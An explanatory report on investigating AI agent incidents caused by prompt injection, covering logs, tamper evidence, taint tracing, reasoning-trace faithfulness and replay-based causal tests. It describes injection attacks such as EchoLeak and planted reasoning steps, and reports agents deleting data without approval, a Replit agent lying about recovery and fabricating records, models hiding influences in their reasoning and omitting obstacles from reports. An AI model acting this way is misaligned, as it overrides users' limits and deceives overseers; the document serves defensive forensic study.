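Logs also expire. Ezell and colleagues reported in 2025 that Anthropic kept inputs and outputs for 30 days by default, and for up to two years where it detected a violation of its usage policies. Anthropic and OpenAI also offered approved customers agreements to store nothing by default. Ezell and colleagues recommend that developers keep complete logs for an initial period and extend it if an investigation begins. They suggest longer periods for agents in riskier settings, such as agents that can make purchases from a user's account.

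Incident responders can also destroy evidence. CoSAI's *AI Incident Response Framework, V1.0* (2025), from an industry coalition on AI security, lists resetting an agent's memory and purging its conversation history as ways to contain an attack. It also tells responders to make forensic copies before containment. In case B, a technician who wiped the agent's memory before copying it could erase the only sign of a rival explanation, such as an old note that the user likes an empty inbox.

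Dehghantanha and Homayoun point out that the longest-lasting evidence in their list, the weights and training data, usually stays with the provider, out of reach of the firm that first suffers the harm. The evidence closest to that firm disappears unless the firm has prepared to preserve it. The firm can do little to secure evidence of poisoned training data, but it can prepare for planted text by logging the contexts that its own software assembles.

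Article 12 of the EU's AI Act will require high-risk systems to record events automatically. Dehghantanha and Homayoun expect this to raise the minimum that investigators can count on finding. However, the amended timetable delays this requirement until December 2027 or later, and a log of events need not contain full contexts.

### What survives on an agent's disk

Gruber and Hilgert's disk study of the OpenClaw assistant shows what an ordinary installation retains. Their best source was the session transcript, a file in which each line is one message or event. It records every tool call with its arguments and an identifier that links the call to its result. When a user deletes a session, OpenClaw only renames the transcript, so the contents remain. Dated backups of the configuration let an investigator estimate which settings were in force at a given time. The transcript also preserved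 the agent's edits to its own memory files, which Gruber and Hilgert could use to work out what earlier versions had contained.

OpenClaw does not store the context itself, so an investigator can only approximate it by reading the transcript up to the step in question and adding the memory files as they probably stood. This misses any change that a person made to those files outside the agent. OpenClaw sometimes saves a report on the prompt it assembled, but the report may be absent or may reflect only the latest state. The report also omits the full descriptions of the agent's tools, which is a serious gap because Ezell and colleagues describe attackers hiding instructions in those descriptions.

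Investigators can check the transcript against OpenClaw's runtime logs. If a tool call appears in the log but not in the transcript, somebody may have tampered with the transcript. But OpenClaw deletes log files older than 24 hours when it starts, so an investigator who restarts the agent to observe it may erase the record of its earlier behavior.

The transcript also marks each point where OpenClaw compacted (condensed) its context. An investigator could use these marks to test Summer Yue's explanation that compaction led to the deletion of her emails. If the transcript showed no compaction before the first deletion, the explanation would be wrong. Otherwise it would remain possible, but the investigator would still have to check whether the condensed context had dropped the instruction to wait for approval.

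Gruber and Hilgert examined one version of a fast-changing program on one operating system, and they analyzed only the disk, not working memory or network traffic. They also found that the same request did not always leave the same traces. When asked for a reminder, the agent sometimes created a scheduled task and sometimes edited a file of periodic duties. An investigator who looks only for the scheduled task could wrongly conclude that the agent had ignored the request.

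### Unaltered records and complete records

A trustworthy log needs integrity (nobody has altered it) and completeness (nothing relevant is missing). Engineers can make alterations detectable by computing a hash, a short fingerprint that no longer matches if anyone changes the file, and depositing it with an outside service that records the time. *An Evidence Model for Agentic Processes* (Brömme, 2026) explains that this shows that a record matches its fingerprint and existed by a certain time, but not that the record is true or that the system captured every event. A digital signature likewise ties a record to a key but does not show that the signer was honest.

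*From Agent Traces to Trust* (Wang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 71 works on recording and tracing what agents do and found that few reported any protection against tampering. So investigators often can't assume even that the logs are unaltered.

Completeness is harder because a log can't reveal its own gaps. Brömme proposes measuring coverage as

C = M / N_expected,

where N_expected is the number of events that the system should have recorded and M is the number of those for which a valid record exists. The expected number has to come from somewhere other than the log.

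In case A, the agent forwarded invoices to an address that appeared in a planted email. Suppose the firm's policy is to record every email the agent opens. The mail server shows that the agent opened 40, and the agent's log contains 38 of them. Coverage is 38/40, or 0.95, and either of the missing emails could have contained the same address. If the investigator had taken the expected number from the agent's own log, the result would have been 38/38, which hides the gap. Even a coverage of 1 does not rule out unrecorded events that nobody expected, such as the bookkeeper pasting in a file by hand.

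For case A, gaps in the log matter more than tampering, because a log that is missing two emails can't show that the address appeared nowhere else, even if its seal is intact.

### What a missing record means

Operators often require a person to approve risky actions. If an investigator finds a bulk deletion with no recorded approval, the agent may have acted without permission, or the approval may have been given but not recorded. *Intrusion Detection for Agentic Processes* (Brömme, 2026), a proposed design for monitoring agents, assigns one of four states to each event that policy requires, based on whether a matching record exists and whether the recording channels were working at the time.

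| State | What the investigator has | Example: approval required before a bulk deletion |
|---|---|---|
| Observed | A valid matching record | The approval system holds the user's consent, dated before the deletion |
| Unobserved | No matching record, although the required channels were working | The approval system ran normally and holds nothing |
| Violated | Reliable records that establish the contrary | The user refused, and the agent deleted the messages anyway |
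| Unknown | A failed channel, an unresolved conflict between sources, or a record that nobody can match with confidence | The approval system was down for that hour |

Brömme uses "working" only when every required source was active, with no known gap, and the investigator can tell whose action each record describes and when it happened. If nobody can establish this, the state is Unknown.

An Unobserved approval may still have taken place. The user may have agreed over the phone or in an application that the monitor doesn't cover. In one of Brömme's examples, an agent reads a document that seems to tell it to skip approval, passes a message to another agent, and a privileged tool call follows with no approval on record. Brömme still requires the finding to state that someone may have approved the call outside the system, and that the evidence does not prove the document caused it.

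When investigators look for planted text and find none, the strength of that evidence depends on what the operator logged. If the operator logged every context in full, an injection is Unobserved, which is fairly good evidence against one. If the operator kept only a list of tool calls, the state is Unknown, and reporting that "no injection was found" would be falsely reassuring.

### From exposure to association

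Brömme allows a finding to name a possible source for an agent's action only if there is an identifiable untrusted source, evidence that its content reached the agent or was moving toward it, and a path to the action that fits the order of events. Similar wording can strengthen the link only when the investigator can also trace how the content travelled.

Case B shows why similar wording isn't enough to establish that a planted email caused the action. Suppose the email told assistants to "clear old mail", and the agent reported that it was "clearing out old messages". The phrases match closely, but the user's request alone would lead to similar words, since almost anyone tidying an inbox would describe the job that way. A match is stronger evidence when the agent could hardly have produced the shared detail by itself, as with the exact address in case A. The email must also have arrived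 before the action. If it arrived an hour after the invoices went out, the agent must have got the address elsewhere, perhaps from an earlier message by the same attacker.

Meeting all three conditions establishes an association. Brömme calls such an action "source-associated" and states that the label does not establish a cause. In an inbox, for example, every message from an outsider that the agent opened before the first deletion is an identifiable untrusted source that reached the agent in time. A harmless newsletter can meet those conditions as well as the planted email does. The planted email stands out because it asked for deletion, but the user's request also invited deletion.

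Wang, Zhang and colleagues draw a related distinction between what happened in a run, what influenced the outcome and what evidence supports it. A false entry in an agent's memory, for example, can cause an action without giving a good reason for it. An investigator may also find that an email would have justified the deletion if it had come from the user, but that doesn't show whether the email influenced the agent.

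### Tracking information from source to action

Finding these paths by hand is slow, so several research groups have tried to automate it. In ordinary software, programmers can mark data from an untrusted source and follow every copy through the computer's memory, a method called taint analysis. The method fails with a language model, which may paraphrase the data or act on it without copying anything. *Ghost in the Agent* (Cai, Tang and colleagues, 2026) presents NeuroTaint, a tool that looks for such connections in a finished trace.

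The operator first lists the tools that can bring in outside text, called sources, and the tools whose actions can do harm, called sinks. Reading email is a source and sending email is a sink. For each use of a sink, NeuroTaint works back through the trace to every source that could have reached it, including text that the agent stored in memory days before. It then compares the source text with the details of the action. It looks for:

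- a unique marker that it attached to the source text when the agent read it
- shared strings of characters
- similar meaning, measured with a separate language-processing model
- similar meaning in any single passage of a long document

If nothing matches, NeuroTaint gives a language model the agent's original history and a version with neutral text in place of the source. The model predicts whether the agent would still have taken the action. In case A, the forwarding address would match at once. In case B, a command to delete messages contains little more than their identifiers, so NeuroTaint would have to rely on the model's prediction.

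The published prompt only has the model predict what the agent would have done, so it is not an actual removal test. The model also produces the confidence figure itself, and Cai and colleagues say this figure should not be read as a calibrated probability. Because NeuroTaint replaces one source at a time, it can fail to identify either of two planted emails as a cause when each was enough to trigger the action on its own.

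Cai and colleagues tested NeuroTaint on 400 scenarios they built across 20 agent frameworks. They designed half of the scenarios so that outside text would reach or influence the action.

| | NeuroTaint | FIDES (comparison tool) |
|---|---|---|
| Connections found, of 200 | 187 | 108 |
| False alarms, of 200 | 16 | 106 |
| Precision (share of alarms that were correct) | 0.921 | 0.505 |
| Recall (share of connections found) | 0.935 | 0.540 |
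| F1 (combined score) | 0.928 | 0.522 |

FIDES treats a path from a source to a sink as strong evidence of a connection, so it raised many false alarms when an agent read a web page and then wrote a report. NeuroTaint also has the problem of similar wording, though to a lesser degree. Its false alarms came mostly from scenarios in which the action only shared a topic with the source or used facts the model already had.

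An investigator can't apply the precision figure to real cases, where far fewer than half of the traces contain a genuine injection. Suppose 20 of 1,000 suspicious traces contain a real connection. At the benchmark's rates, NeuroTaint would flag about 19 of them and about 78 of the other 980, so roughly four alarms in five would be false. The actual share of false alarms might be lower, since many of the benchmark's innocent scenarios were deliberately difficult.

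The recall figure also needs careful interpretation because it varied with the agent model. The main test used GPT-4.1-mini. Recall fell to 0.547 with Claude Opus 4.6, partly because the stronger model often declined to act on the planted text, which left no connection to find. The labels were based on what the scenario's designers intended, so these refusals could still count as misses.

More fundamentally, the labels record a designed connection, not whether removing the text changed what the agent did. Investigators can use a NeuroTaint alarm to identify a source to examine and a path to check, which is very useful in a long trace, but the alarm is still only evidence of association. Any language model they use to read logs will also read the planted text, and Brömme and CoSAI both warn that attackers can target monitoring and forensic tools.

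### What outsiders could learn from EchoLeak

People outside the organisation that runs an agent seldom have any of these records. This makes it hard for them to tell whether a flaw such as EchoLeak, which the security firm Aim Security reported in Microsoft 365 Copilot in 2025, caused a particular leak. An attacker could email hidden instructions to a Copilot user, and Copilot could then leak confidential data without the user clicking on anything. According to SecurityWeek's *‘EchoLeak’ AI Attack Enabled Theft of Sensitive Data via Microsoft 365 Copilot*, Microsoft patched the flaw and classified it as critical.

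Ezell and colleagues could fill in only part of their framework when they used public information to look for the causes of the Copilot leak. Copilot's surrounding software had failed to filter the malicious input or stop the harmful output, but the software's design was not public. An email could trigger the leak, but public accounts did not clearly establish which kinds of email would work. Ezell and colleagues also could not determine which of two explanations for the model's part in the failure was correct, though each would call for a different repair. Copilot may have mistaken the hidden commands for a trusted request, or it may have identified them as malicious and complied anyway.

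They wrote that to go further, investigators would need the logs of the email and the intermediate prompts, the model's reasoning traces, and the change records for Copilot's defences and the patch. The change records are especially important after a repair, because today's Copilot is then a different system from the one being investigated.

Microsoft also said that nobody had exploited the flaw in the wild, according to SC Media's *Microsoft 365 Copilot ‘zero-click’ vulnerability enabled data exfiltration*. This claim rests on an absence of evidence, so its strength depends on where Microsoft looked. If the company had working logs for all the relevant Copilot sessions and searched them, real attacks were Unobserved in Brömme's sense. If the logs covered only some sessions or had expired, the correct state would be Unknown. An outside reader can't tell which from the statement alone. The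 public record firmly supports the finding that the attack was possible, but it includes no harmful action by a victim's agent, so there is no cause to grade.

### What logs alone establish in cases A and B

Suppose the firm in case A saved every context in full. The investigator can show that the planted email was in the context when the agent chose to forward the invoices, and that the address appeared nowhere else in it. The saved text also includes the bookkeeper's request and the firm's standing instructions, so the investigator can check whether anything else told the agent to forward invoices. If nothing did, the investigator can have high confidence that the email supplied the destination, and there are few other explanations for the forwarding itself. Under the HANSARD tiers, the finding would still rate E1 at best, because the investigator has not replayed the run.

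If the firm has only a transcript like OpenClaw's, the order of events may be just as clear, but the claim that the address came from nowhere else is weaker. The agent's memory may have contained the address, and nobody can be sure which memory files the software loaded that morning. The investigator can report an association with a distinctive matching detail, and should say which inputs are missing.

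In case B, the finding stays at "possible" on the drug-safety scale even with perfect logs, because the request to tidy explains the deletions just as well as the planted email does.

Logs can sometimes rule out the email as a cause, though. If the agent had already deleted 300 messages before it opened the planted email, the email did not cause those deletions, and the agent was evidently willing to delete without it. The choice of messages may also help. If the planted text told assistants to remove everything older than 90 days, and the agent deleted exactly those messages although the user had never mentioned a limit, case B would have a distinctive detail much like the address in case A. The investigator would still need to check whether 90 days was a default in the mail program.

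## What the agent's stated reasoning can show

Based on the logs in case B, the planted email and the user's request to tidy explain the deletions equally well. The agent's own account may help. Many models write out their reasoning before they choose a tool call, and the software may save that text in the trace. The agent can also explain its actions later, when somebody asks. Only the earlier text could have influenced the deletions, because the agent wrote the later answer after the messages were gone.

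### What reasoning written beforehand can reveal

Suppose that in the trace for case B, the agent writes just before the first deletion: "The mail team's message asks assistants to clear old mail, so I will do that now." Here the agent cites the planted instruction and says it will follow it. This also singles out the planted email from the newsletters the agent opened that morning, which the order of events alone could not do.

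Reasoning can also suggest how an agent came to accept an injected instruction. Jia, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *The Window Is in the Reasoning*, describe a run in a simulated bank where the agent, in its reasoning, took an injected instruction for a note from the user. It wavered between that note and the real task, then redirected a scheduled payment to the attacker's account. Ezell and colleagues wanted Copilot's reasoning traces for the same purpose when they examined the EchoLeak flaw.

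A trace can also provide evidence that the planted text did not cause the action. If the agent wrote a plan to delete everything older than a month and only then opened the email containing the planted text, the email did not produce the plan. This inference depends on the order of the records, so it holds even if the agent describes its own reasons inaccurately.

An agent's stated reasoning is often unavailable. Jia and colleagues note that many web agents run on closed services that do not expose the model's reasoning. Even a developer may find no reasoning to examine. Financial Express' *AI can explain how it ‘thinks’* reports that some successful simulated attacks by OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra consisted only of tool calls.

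### Whether the reasoning names the real influence

In one experiment in *Language Models Don't Always Say What They Think* (2023), Turpin and colleagues arranged a prompt's example questions so that the right answer was always "(A)". The models leaned toward (A) on new questions and wrote plausible arguments for it, without mentioning the pattern. *A Systematic Survey of Security Threats and Defenses in LLM-Based AI Agents* (2026) concludes that an audit is unsound if it relies on reasoning that does not reflect the model's actual computation.

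Newer models that reason at length do not always mention the influence either. Exame's *IA escreve justificativas falsas para as próprias respostas* (2026) describes an April 2025 experiment in which Anthropic gave two models hints about the answers to test questions. When a hint changed the answer, Claude 3.7 Sonnet mentioned it 25% of the time and DeepSeek R1 39%. The researchers then rewarded models for choosing wrong answers that the hints pointed to, and the models often wrote false justifications for those answers.

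In *Beyond the Black Box*, Siegel and Turpin discuss a cue that is closer to planted text, a line in the prompt stating that a Stanford professor believes the answer is A. Models that had learned to exploit such cues argued for A on its merits. Models first trained to acknowledge such cues also learned to exploit them, but almost always mentioned the cue when they did. An investigator therefore can't assume that two models will mention an influence equally often.

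Counting mentions may also make the reasoning look less accurate than it is. Exame reports on a July 2026 paper in which Kerem Zaman and Shashank Srivastava showed that a hint can shape the written steps without being named. For some models, more than half of the explanations that had failed for not mentioning the hint were rated faithful by other measures. In case B, the agent might reason about a 90-day limit that appears only in the planted email, without ever referring to the email. A search for the sender's name would miss this, so investigators should compare the content of the reasoning with that of the email.

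### Agents that obeyed planted text

Jia and colleagues tested injected instructions rather than hints about exam answers, mainly on the small model Qwen3-8B. They replayed simulated tasks up to the point where the agent first read the planted text, then let the agent continue from there several times. In some banking tasks, the agent obeyed the injection in some runs and resisted it in others. In those tasks, the agent discussed the injection early in its reasoning in most of the runs where it obeyed and in nearly half of the runs where it resisted.

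A bare mention of the injection is therefore weak evidence. Even if every obedient run had discussed the injection, finding a discussion would only slightly more than double the odds that a run had obeyed. How the agent uses the instruction in its reasoning is more informative than whether it mentions it.

In one banking task, the injection told the agent to change the account password. In the first half of its reasoning in one run, the agent looked for last month's bill and concluded that the user's message was unclear and might be a test. That half did not mention a password or the injected text. The agent still changed the password, both in that run and in all four reruns that continued from the halfway point. Six language models that read the same half of the reasoning all estimated a near-zero chance that the agent would obey the injection.

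Jia and colleagues also cut the reasoning at several points and resampled the rest to measure when the decision formed. In the banking tasks with mixed outcomes, the first 30% of the reasoning accounted for 36% of the variation that remained after the agent read the injection, and the first 70% accounted for 62%. The written reasoning thus helped determine the action, even when it left out the cause. These results all come from one set of simulated tasks and may not hold for the largest current models.

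### How training can make a trace silent

Developers can make written reasoning less informative without meaning to. *Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely* (Dragan and Popa, 2026) describes a training run at Google in which a penalty for taking shortcuts accidentally applied to the model's written reasoning. The run was small and not part of any production model, according to a passage from Google's safety report quoted in *Vincent Cheng's Shortform* (Cheng, 2026). During training, mentions of shortcuts in the reasoning fell by 61%, while signs of shortcuts in the solutions rose by 26%. The share of shortcuts that the model took without mentioning them rose from 11.2% to 36.4%.

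In a comparable run where the penalty was calculated without the reasoning, mentions of shortcuts stayed roughly constant, so the penalty probably caused the silence. The Decoder's *Suppressing AI's bad thoughts just teaches it to scheme in private* describes a similar effect that OpenAI had reported in an earlier experiment.

Silence about an injection is some evidence that the injection had no effect, but its strength depends on how often the model leaves out a real influence. Let s be the share of injection-caused actions whose traces never mention the injection. Suppose the investigator starts with even odds, and that the trace would certainly be silent if the text had no influence. Then

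P(text caused the action | silent trace) = s / (s + 1).

The following table uses the published omission rates as stand-ins for s.

| Where the rate comes from | s | Probability that remains after a silent trace |
|---|---|---|
| Google's training run, at the start | 11.2% | 10% |
| Google's training run, at the end | 36.4% | 27% |
| DeepSeek R1, exam hints | 61% | 38% |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet, exam hints | 75% | 43% |

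These rates are for shortcuts and hints, so they don't carry over directly to a real injection. They do show that the same trace, with no mention of the email, can nearly rule the email out as the cause or barely change the finding. The probabilities would also be higher if uninfluenced runs often discussed the planted text, because not mentioning it would then be weaker evidence that a run was uninfluenced. A firm that rents its model usually can't see how the provider trained it, but it can ask whether any of the training penalised the model's reasoning.

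Attackers can also try to shape the agent's reasoning. Korgul, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *It's a TRAP! Task-Redirecting Agent Persuasion Benchmark for Web Agents*, planted text in copies of popular websites. One calendar entry contained a request to keep narration brief and numbered "reasoning steps" that led to a malicious link. If an agent copied those steps, its trace would look like the agent's own plan. Newer models may be better at following this kind of request. Financial Express reports that in tests with reasoning of moderate length, GPT-6 Astra followed instructions to modify its reasoning 60.9% of the time, compared with 1.7% for GPT-5.5 Thinking. Those instructions came from researchers, not from planted text.

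### Questioning the agent afterwards

When somebody asks an agent why it deleted the messages, the model generates an answer from whatever is in its context. The context usually includes a record of the agent's actions and the wording of the question, but it may not include the original reasoning, which the software may have discarded or condensed. The answer is therefore closer to an interpretation of the log than to a memory of the decision.

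An agent's answer can also draw on information in the question. When asked whether it remembered the instruction to wait, the agent that deleted Summer Yue's emails said it did. If the question restated the instruction, the agent could have given that answer even if compaction had removed the original.

An agent's later answers can mislead people about the facts as well as the motive. In July 2025, a coding agent on the Replit platform deleted a live database during an explicit freeze on changes. According to AI Investigations, an open guide for investigators of such events, the agent then falsely claimed that restoring the earlier version was impossible. Anyone who believed this might have stopped trying to recover the data. The agent also fabricated records, which contaminated the evidence of its conduct.

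In the Replit case, a person could check the agent's answer by attempting the restoration. A statement such as "I deleted the messages because an email told me to" can't be checked as quickly. The closest check is a replay without the email. AI Investigations lists no published investigation of the Replit deletion, so the reason for the agent's false answer is unknown.

AI Investigations advises responders not to ask an agent for its reasons in the first hours. A question in the original session adds text to the evidence and may trigger compaction. The planted email may also still be in the context, and the agent may still have its tools. It is safer to preserve the session first, then question a copy that can't act. The guide treats findings from such reruns as rates, so an investigator should ask several times and vary the wording. If the agent blames the email only when the question mentions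 it, the answer is very weak evidence.

Asking for more detailed reasoning is unlikely to help. *Measuring and curing reasoning rigidity* (2026) tested this on DeepSeek-V3.2 with 100 sentiment analysis examples. When asked to explain why each step of its reasoning was necessary, the model wrote about 18 steps instead of 12, but the paper's measure of how much the answer depended on individual steps rose only from 14.1% to 15.4%.

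An agent's routine end-of-task report has similar problems. *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, by thezvi, quotes OpenAI's finding that both GPT-6.2 models were more likely than GPT-6 Astra to omit known obstacles when reporting their work. If the bookkeeper's agent in case A had finished with "summary complete", that report would not be evidence that nothing else happened.

### Whether self-reports deserve any causal weight

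Sardianos and colleagues would give an agent's stated reasons no weight as evidence of cause. Their HANSARD design links events in a graph, and an agent's account of its own reasoning enters that graph with no causal connections. They are designing for agents that may anticipate an investigation and write explanations that excuse themselves. Investigators would need to examine such an explanation before relying on it. If they accepted it as a link between the email and the deletion, part of their finding would rest on the word of the agent under investigation.

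Ezell and colleagues, by contrast, treat reasoning traces as one of the most useful records an investigator can have. In their framework, traces can help identify system factors, contextual factors and cognitive errors. For example, a trace may contain an explicit false assumption. They also cite Turpin's work and accept that the stated reasoning may differ from what produced the action. Investigators use the framework to generate hypotheses, which they then have to test.

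Investigators of real incidents have found reasoning traces useful. Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research led an inquiry into the 2026 attack on the AI company Hugging Face by OpenAI agents. Infobae's *OpenAI admite que GPT-6 Astra reduce la capacidad humana para vigilar* (2026) quotes him as writing that the work would have been much harder without reasoning transcripts.

Neither side would call the email a cause on the agent's word alone, so they disagree less than they seem to. Sardianos and colleagues are right to exclude the agent's explanation from the proof, but their rule risks leaving out Jia and colleagues' demonstration that the reasoning text can affect what the agent does next. An investigator can record that a passage of reasoning came before the deletion, and test whether changing it changes the action, without accepting its account of the agent's motives.

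Ezell and colleagues are right about where to look for hypotheses, but a persuasive reasoning trace can also make a reader less careful. Exame reports a simulation by the UK's AI Security Institute in which GPT-6.2 Astra checked records of violations by GPT-6 Astra. It missed 19% of the violations when it saw only the actions, and 51% when it also saw the full reasoning. OpenAI did not publish the number of records or explain the result, and in other experiments seeing the reasoning helped the reader catch problems. Human investigators may also react differently from a model. Still, they lose little by writing down what the actions suggest before they read the reasoning.

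### Adding a trace to the grade

For case B, the effect of reasoning written before the deletions depends on what else the records contain.

| What the reasoning contains | What the other records show | Effect on the finding |
|---|---|---|
| It cites the email and adopts the instruction | The email was in the context first | The email becomes the leading explanation, but the grade stays at "possible" until a removal test |
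| It calls the email suspicious and plans deletions to satisfy the user | The deletions follow no rule found in the email | The user's request becomes the leading explanation |
| It never mentions the email | The deletions match a 90-day limit found only in the email | The match outweighs the silence |
| It never mentions the email | The deletions have no distinctive feature | The email becomes somewhat less likely, by an amount that depends on the model |
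| It sets out the deletions in full | The agent opened the email afterwards | The email did not cause the original plan |

The second row needs some caution. Financial Express reports that in the AI Security Institute's tests, GPT-6 Astra often recognised the limits of its task in its reasoning and went beyond them anyway. An agent that writes "this looks like an attack" may likewise still follow the injected instructions.

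When an agent's stated reasoning agrees with its action, the reasoning is not independent evidence of the cause, because the same model produced both and the same planted text could have shaped both. The first row is therefore rated only "possible" on the drug-safety scale, even though the trace seems to contain a confession. Anthropic's later revision of its account of incidents in its cyber evaluations suggests that even a developer with good access to its own models can misjudge why they acted.

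In case A, the stranger's address already links the forwarding to the planted email, so a trace that quotes the instruction would hardly change the grade. It could still show whether the agent mistook the paragraph for a request from the bookkeeper, which would help the firm choose a repair. The report should attribute such a claim to the trace. Lemieux and Abouzeid use "believed" only to describe what a reasoning trace contains, not to claim a mental state. A plainer wording is "The reasoning before the forwarding described the paragraph as the user's request."

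## Replaying the run without the injected text

In case B, the logs and the agent's written reasoning leave both the planted email and the user's request to tidy as plausible explanations for the deletions. This evidence comes from a run in which the email was present, so it doesn't show what the agent would have done without the planted instruction. In the removal test, an investigator restores the agent to the moment before it read the email, removes the instruction and lets the agent continue. Because the model samples its actions, the investigator does this many times and compares the results with runs that still contain the instruction.

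### How to run a removal test

1. Restore the state from just before the agent read the planted text, including the context, the model version and settings, the agent's memory and the contents of the mailbox.
2. Write down what will count as the harmful action, how many runs to do, and how large a difference will count as an effect.
3. Replace the real tools with stand-ins that return recorded or simulated results.
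4. Run the agent many times with the planted text in place.
5. Run it as many times with only the planted text removed.
6. Run it as many times with neutral text of the same length in its place.
7. Compare how often the harmful action occurs in each set of runs (each "arm" of the test), with an interval for every rate.

To measure the total effect of the injected text, the investigator has to restart the run in step 1 from a point before the text arrived. If the investigator instead restarts just before the deletions and cuts the email out of the context there, the text could still influence the agent. By then the agent may have written "I will clear old mail, as the message asks", or compaction may have copied the instruction into a summary. Pakhomov and Nijkamp (2026), in *Attributing Agent Failures to Their History Needs an Executed Counterfactual*, point out that editing the agent's history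 while keeping the rest of the world fixed measures only the direct effect of what the agent is shown.

Choosing how much to remove is harder. Mahale (2026), in *Causal Attribution for Agentic Decisions*, rejects testing a step in an agent's run by removing it, because a run with a missing step is unlike those the agent normally encounters, and its behaviour there may reveal little about the original run. This is a good reason not to delete the whole tool result, but it applies less to cutting one paragraph from an email, since what remains is an ordinary email. Sardianos and colleagues add that whatever is removed should be absent from later steps, not replaced with an error message that the agent might react to.

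Removing a paragraph also shortens the context, and that alone might change the agent's behavior. The neutral arm tests for this by replacing the paragraph with unrelated text of the same length. In case B, the replacement could be a notice about the office kitchen. If the agent deletes as often with the notice as with the planted instruction, the instruction's content had little to do with the deletion.

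The definition of the harmful action should be a rule that a computer can check. Mahale would keep language models out of this rule, because a model that judges outcomes adds its own variation to the result. The rule also determines what the test can show. In case A, counting only invoices sent to the stranger's address would give a rate of zero almost by definition, because the agent can't know that address once the planted paragraph is gone. Counting any invoice sent outside the firm tests whether the agent would have forwarded invoices at all. For case B, a workable rule is that the agent deletes at least 100 messages without asking. An investigator who picked that number after seeing the results could choose whichever one most implicated the email.

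### From two rates to a finding about the cause

Suppose the investigators do 40 runs with the injected text and 40 without it in each case. The ranges in brackets are 95% intervals. The intervals for single rates use the Wilson method, which works well for rates near 0% or 100%.

| | Case A: invoices sent outside the firm | Case B: at least 100 messages deleted |
|---|---|---|
| With the planted text | 34 of 40, or 85% (71 to 93%) | 34 of 40, or 85% (71 to 93%) |
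| Text removed | 1 of 40, or 2.5% (0.4 to 13%) | 22 of 40, or 55% (40 to 69%) |
| Difference | 82.5 points (65 to 91) | 30 points (10 to 47) |
| Share of actions that needed the text, at least | 97% | 35% |
| Share of actions that needed the text, at most | 100% | 53% |

The difference, p₁ − p₀, is the effect of the text on the chance of the action. It is above zero in both cases even after allowing for sampling error. But an investigator usually wants to know something else: given that the agent did delete the messages with the email present, how likely is it that it would not have done so without the email? Tian and Pearl (2013), in *Probabilities of Causation*, call this the probability of necessity, PN, and show that two rates can only confine it to a range:

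max(0, p₁ − p₀) / p₁ ≤ PN ≤ min(p₁, 1 − p₀) / p₁.

To see why, suppose there are 100 occasions like the one in case B. The agent deletes on 85 of them with the text and on 55 without it. If all 55 are among the 85, then 30 of the 85 deletions (35%) would not have happened without the text. If the two groups overlap as little as possible, they still share 40 occasions, because 85 and 55 add up to 40 more than 100, and 45 of the 85 deletions (53%) would not have happened without the text. Replays can't determine where in this range the true share lies, because nobody observes the same occasion both with and without the text.

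The 53% figure is correct only if the text prevented a deletion on 15 occasions. This could happen, since an agent might notice a suspicious email and stop to check with the user. The lower figure is a minimum, but it would be exact if an investigator could assume that the text never prevents the action, an assumption known as monotonicity.

Both limits also assume that the runs with and without the text don't differ in any other way. A replay can meet this assumption because the investigator decides which runs contain the text, but old logs usually can't. Suppose the firm compares past sessions with a planted email to sessions without one. If attackers prefer people with huge, neglected inboxes, the agent would have deleted more in those inboxes anyway, and the simple formula would overstate the email's role. Tian and Pearl derive a correction for such confounding, but it requires the rate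 that an experiment would have produced.

Sampling error in the rates carries over to the bounds. In case A, even the least favourable ends of the two intervals, 71% with the text and 13% without, give a lower bound of 82%. In case B, the least favourable ends bring the lower bound almost to zero, though this would require the rate with the text to be overestimated and the rate without it to be underestimated at the same time.

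More runs would narrow the intervals in case B but would not shrink the gap between 35% and 53%. *Bounding Probabilities of Causation with Partial Causal Diagrams* (2026) describes how partial knowledge of the causal structure can tighten such bounds. An investigator who controls the model's random numbers could also run each pair with the same random draws and count how often removing the text changes the outcome. But Mahale shows that the two runs soon stop matching once their contexts differ, and that how often they agree depends on how the software turns random draws into tokens, so the count would partly reflect the software's design. In one simulated example with a pair of distributions over 32 possible tokens, one method produced the same token from both distributions 82% of the time, and another did so 41% of the time.

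In case A, the investigator can report the planted text as a but-for cause with high confidence if the replay is sound. On this evidence, the email in case B is at most a contributing cause. It made deletion more likely, but the agent often deleted without it, and the probability that it made the difference in the original run is between one third and about one half. Tian and Pearl note that courts have often required an exposure to more than double the risk, which guarantees a PN above one half. The injected text multiplied the risk by 34 in case A and by about 1.5 in case B.

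A declared threshold can hide this distinction. Sardianos and colleagues count an event as a cause when the lower end of the interval for its effect exceeds a threshold stated with the finding. The email in case B would qualify for E2, their causal tier, at a threshold of 5 points but not at 20. The verdict alone omits the most useful number, so a report should also state the difference and its bounds.

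### Finding the step that decided the outcome

The removal test requires the investigator to already suspect a particular text. In a long run with dozens of tool calls, it may help to first find where the run went wrong. *Causal Agent Replay* (Shah, 2026) presents an open-source tool for this. The tool keeps every step before step k as recorded, has the model choose step k again from the same context, and lets the run continue from there. It repeats this many times, measures how often the bad outcome returns, and then does the same for the other steps.

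Shah gives the example of a customer-support agent that reads a message containing a planted demand for a refund. The agent looks up the order, decides to refund it, issues the refund and writes a polite confirmation. Shah thinks it would be a mistake to blame the call that issued the refund, because the agent had already made the decision.

Resampling an early step also changes every random choice that follows. An irrelevant lookup can therefore seem to matter because the agent gets another chance at the real decision later. Shah handles this with a point-of-commitment rule that picks the latest step whose effect has an interval that excludes zero. Resampling after that step no longer prevents the harmful action.

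This rule locates a decision but doesn't identify its cause. In case A, choosing again with the planted email still in the context would avert the forwarding in only about 6 of 40 runs, while removing the text averts it in nearly all of them. If an agent always obeyed the email, having it choose again would show no effect. Mahale describes a zero from a step that never varies as the absence of a measurement. To test the email itself, an investigator would need to replace a tool result or edit the history, which Shah's tool can also do.

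Mahale compared Shah's rule with another measure on a simple artificial chain, in which one step retrieves information and a later step acts on it nine times out of ten. In 60 trials, Shah's rule always chose the later step, while Mahale's measure, which reuses the original random draws, chose the retrieval in 52. Mahale does not treat either choice as an error, since Shah's rule identifies the point where the outcome became inevitable and Mahale's measure identifies the step whose own content made the difference. For a suspected injection, Mahale's measure is usually closer to what the investigator wants, because outside text enters at the retrieval. However, in about one run in ten on this chain, the decisive retrieval had a measured effect of exactly zero because its direct and indirect influences cancelled out.

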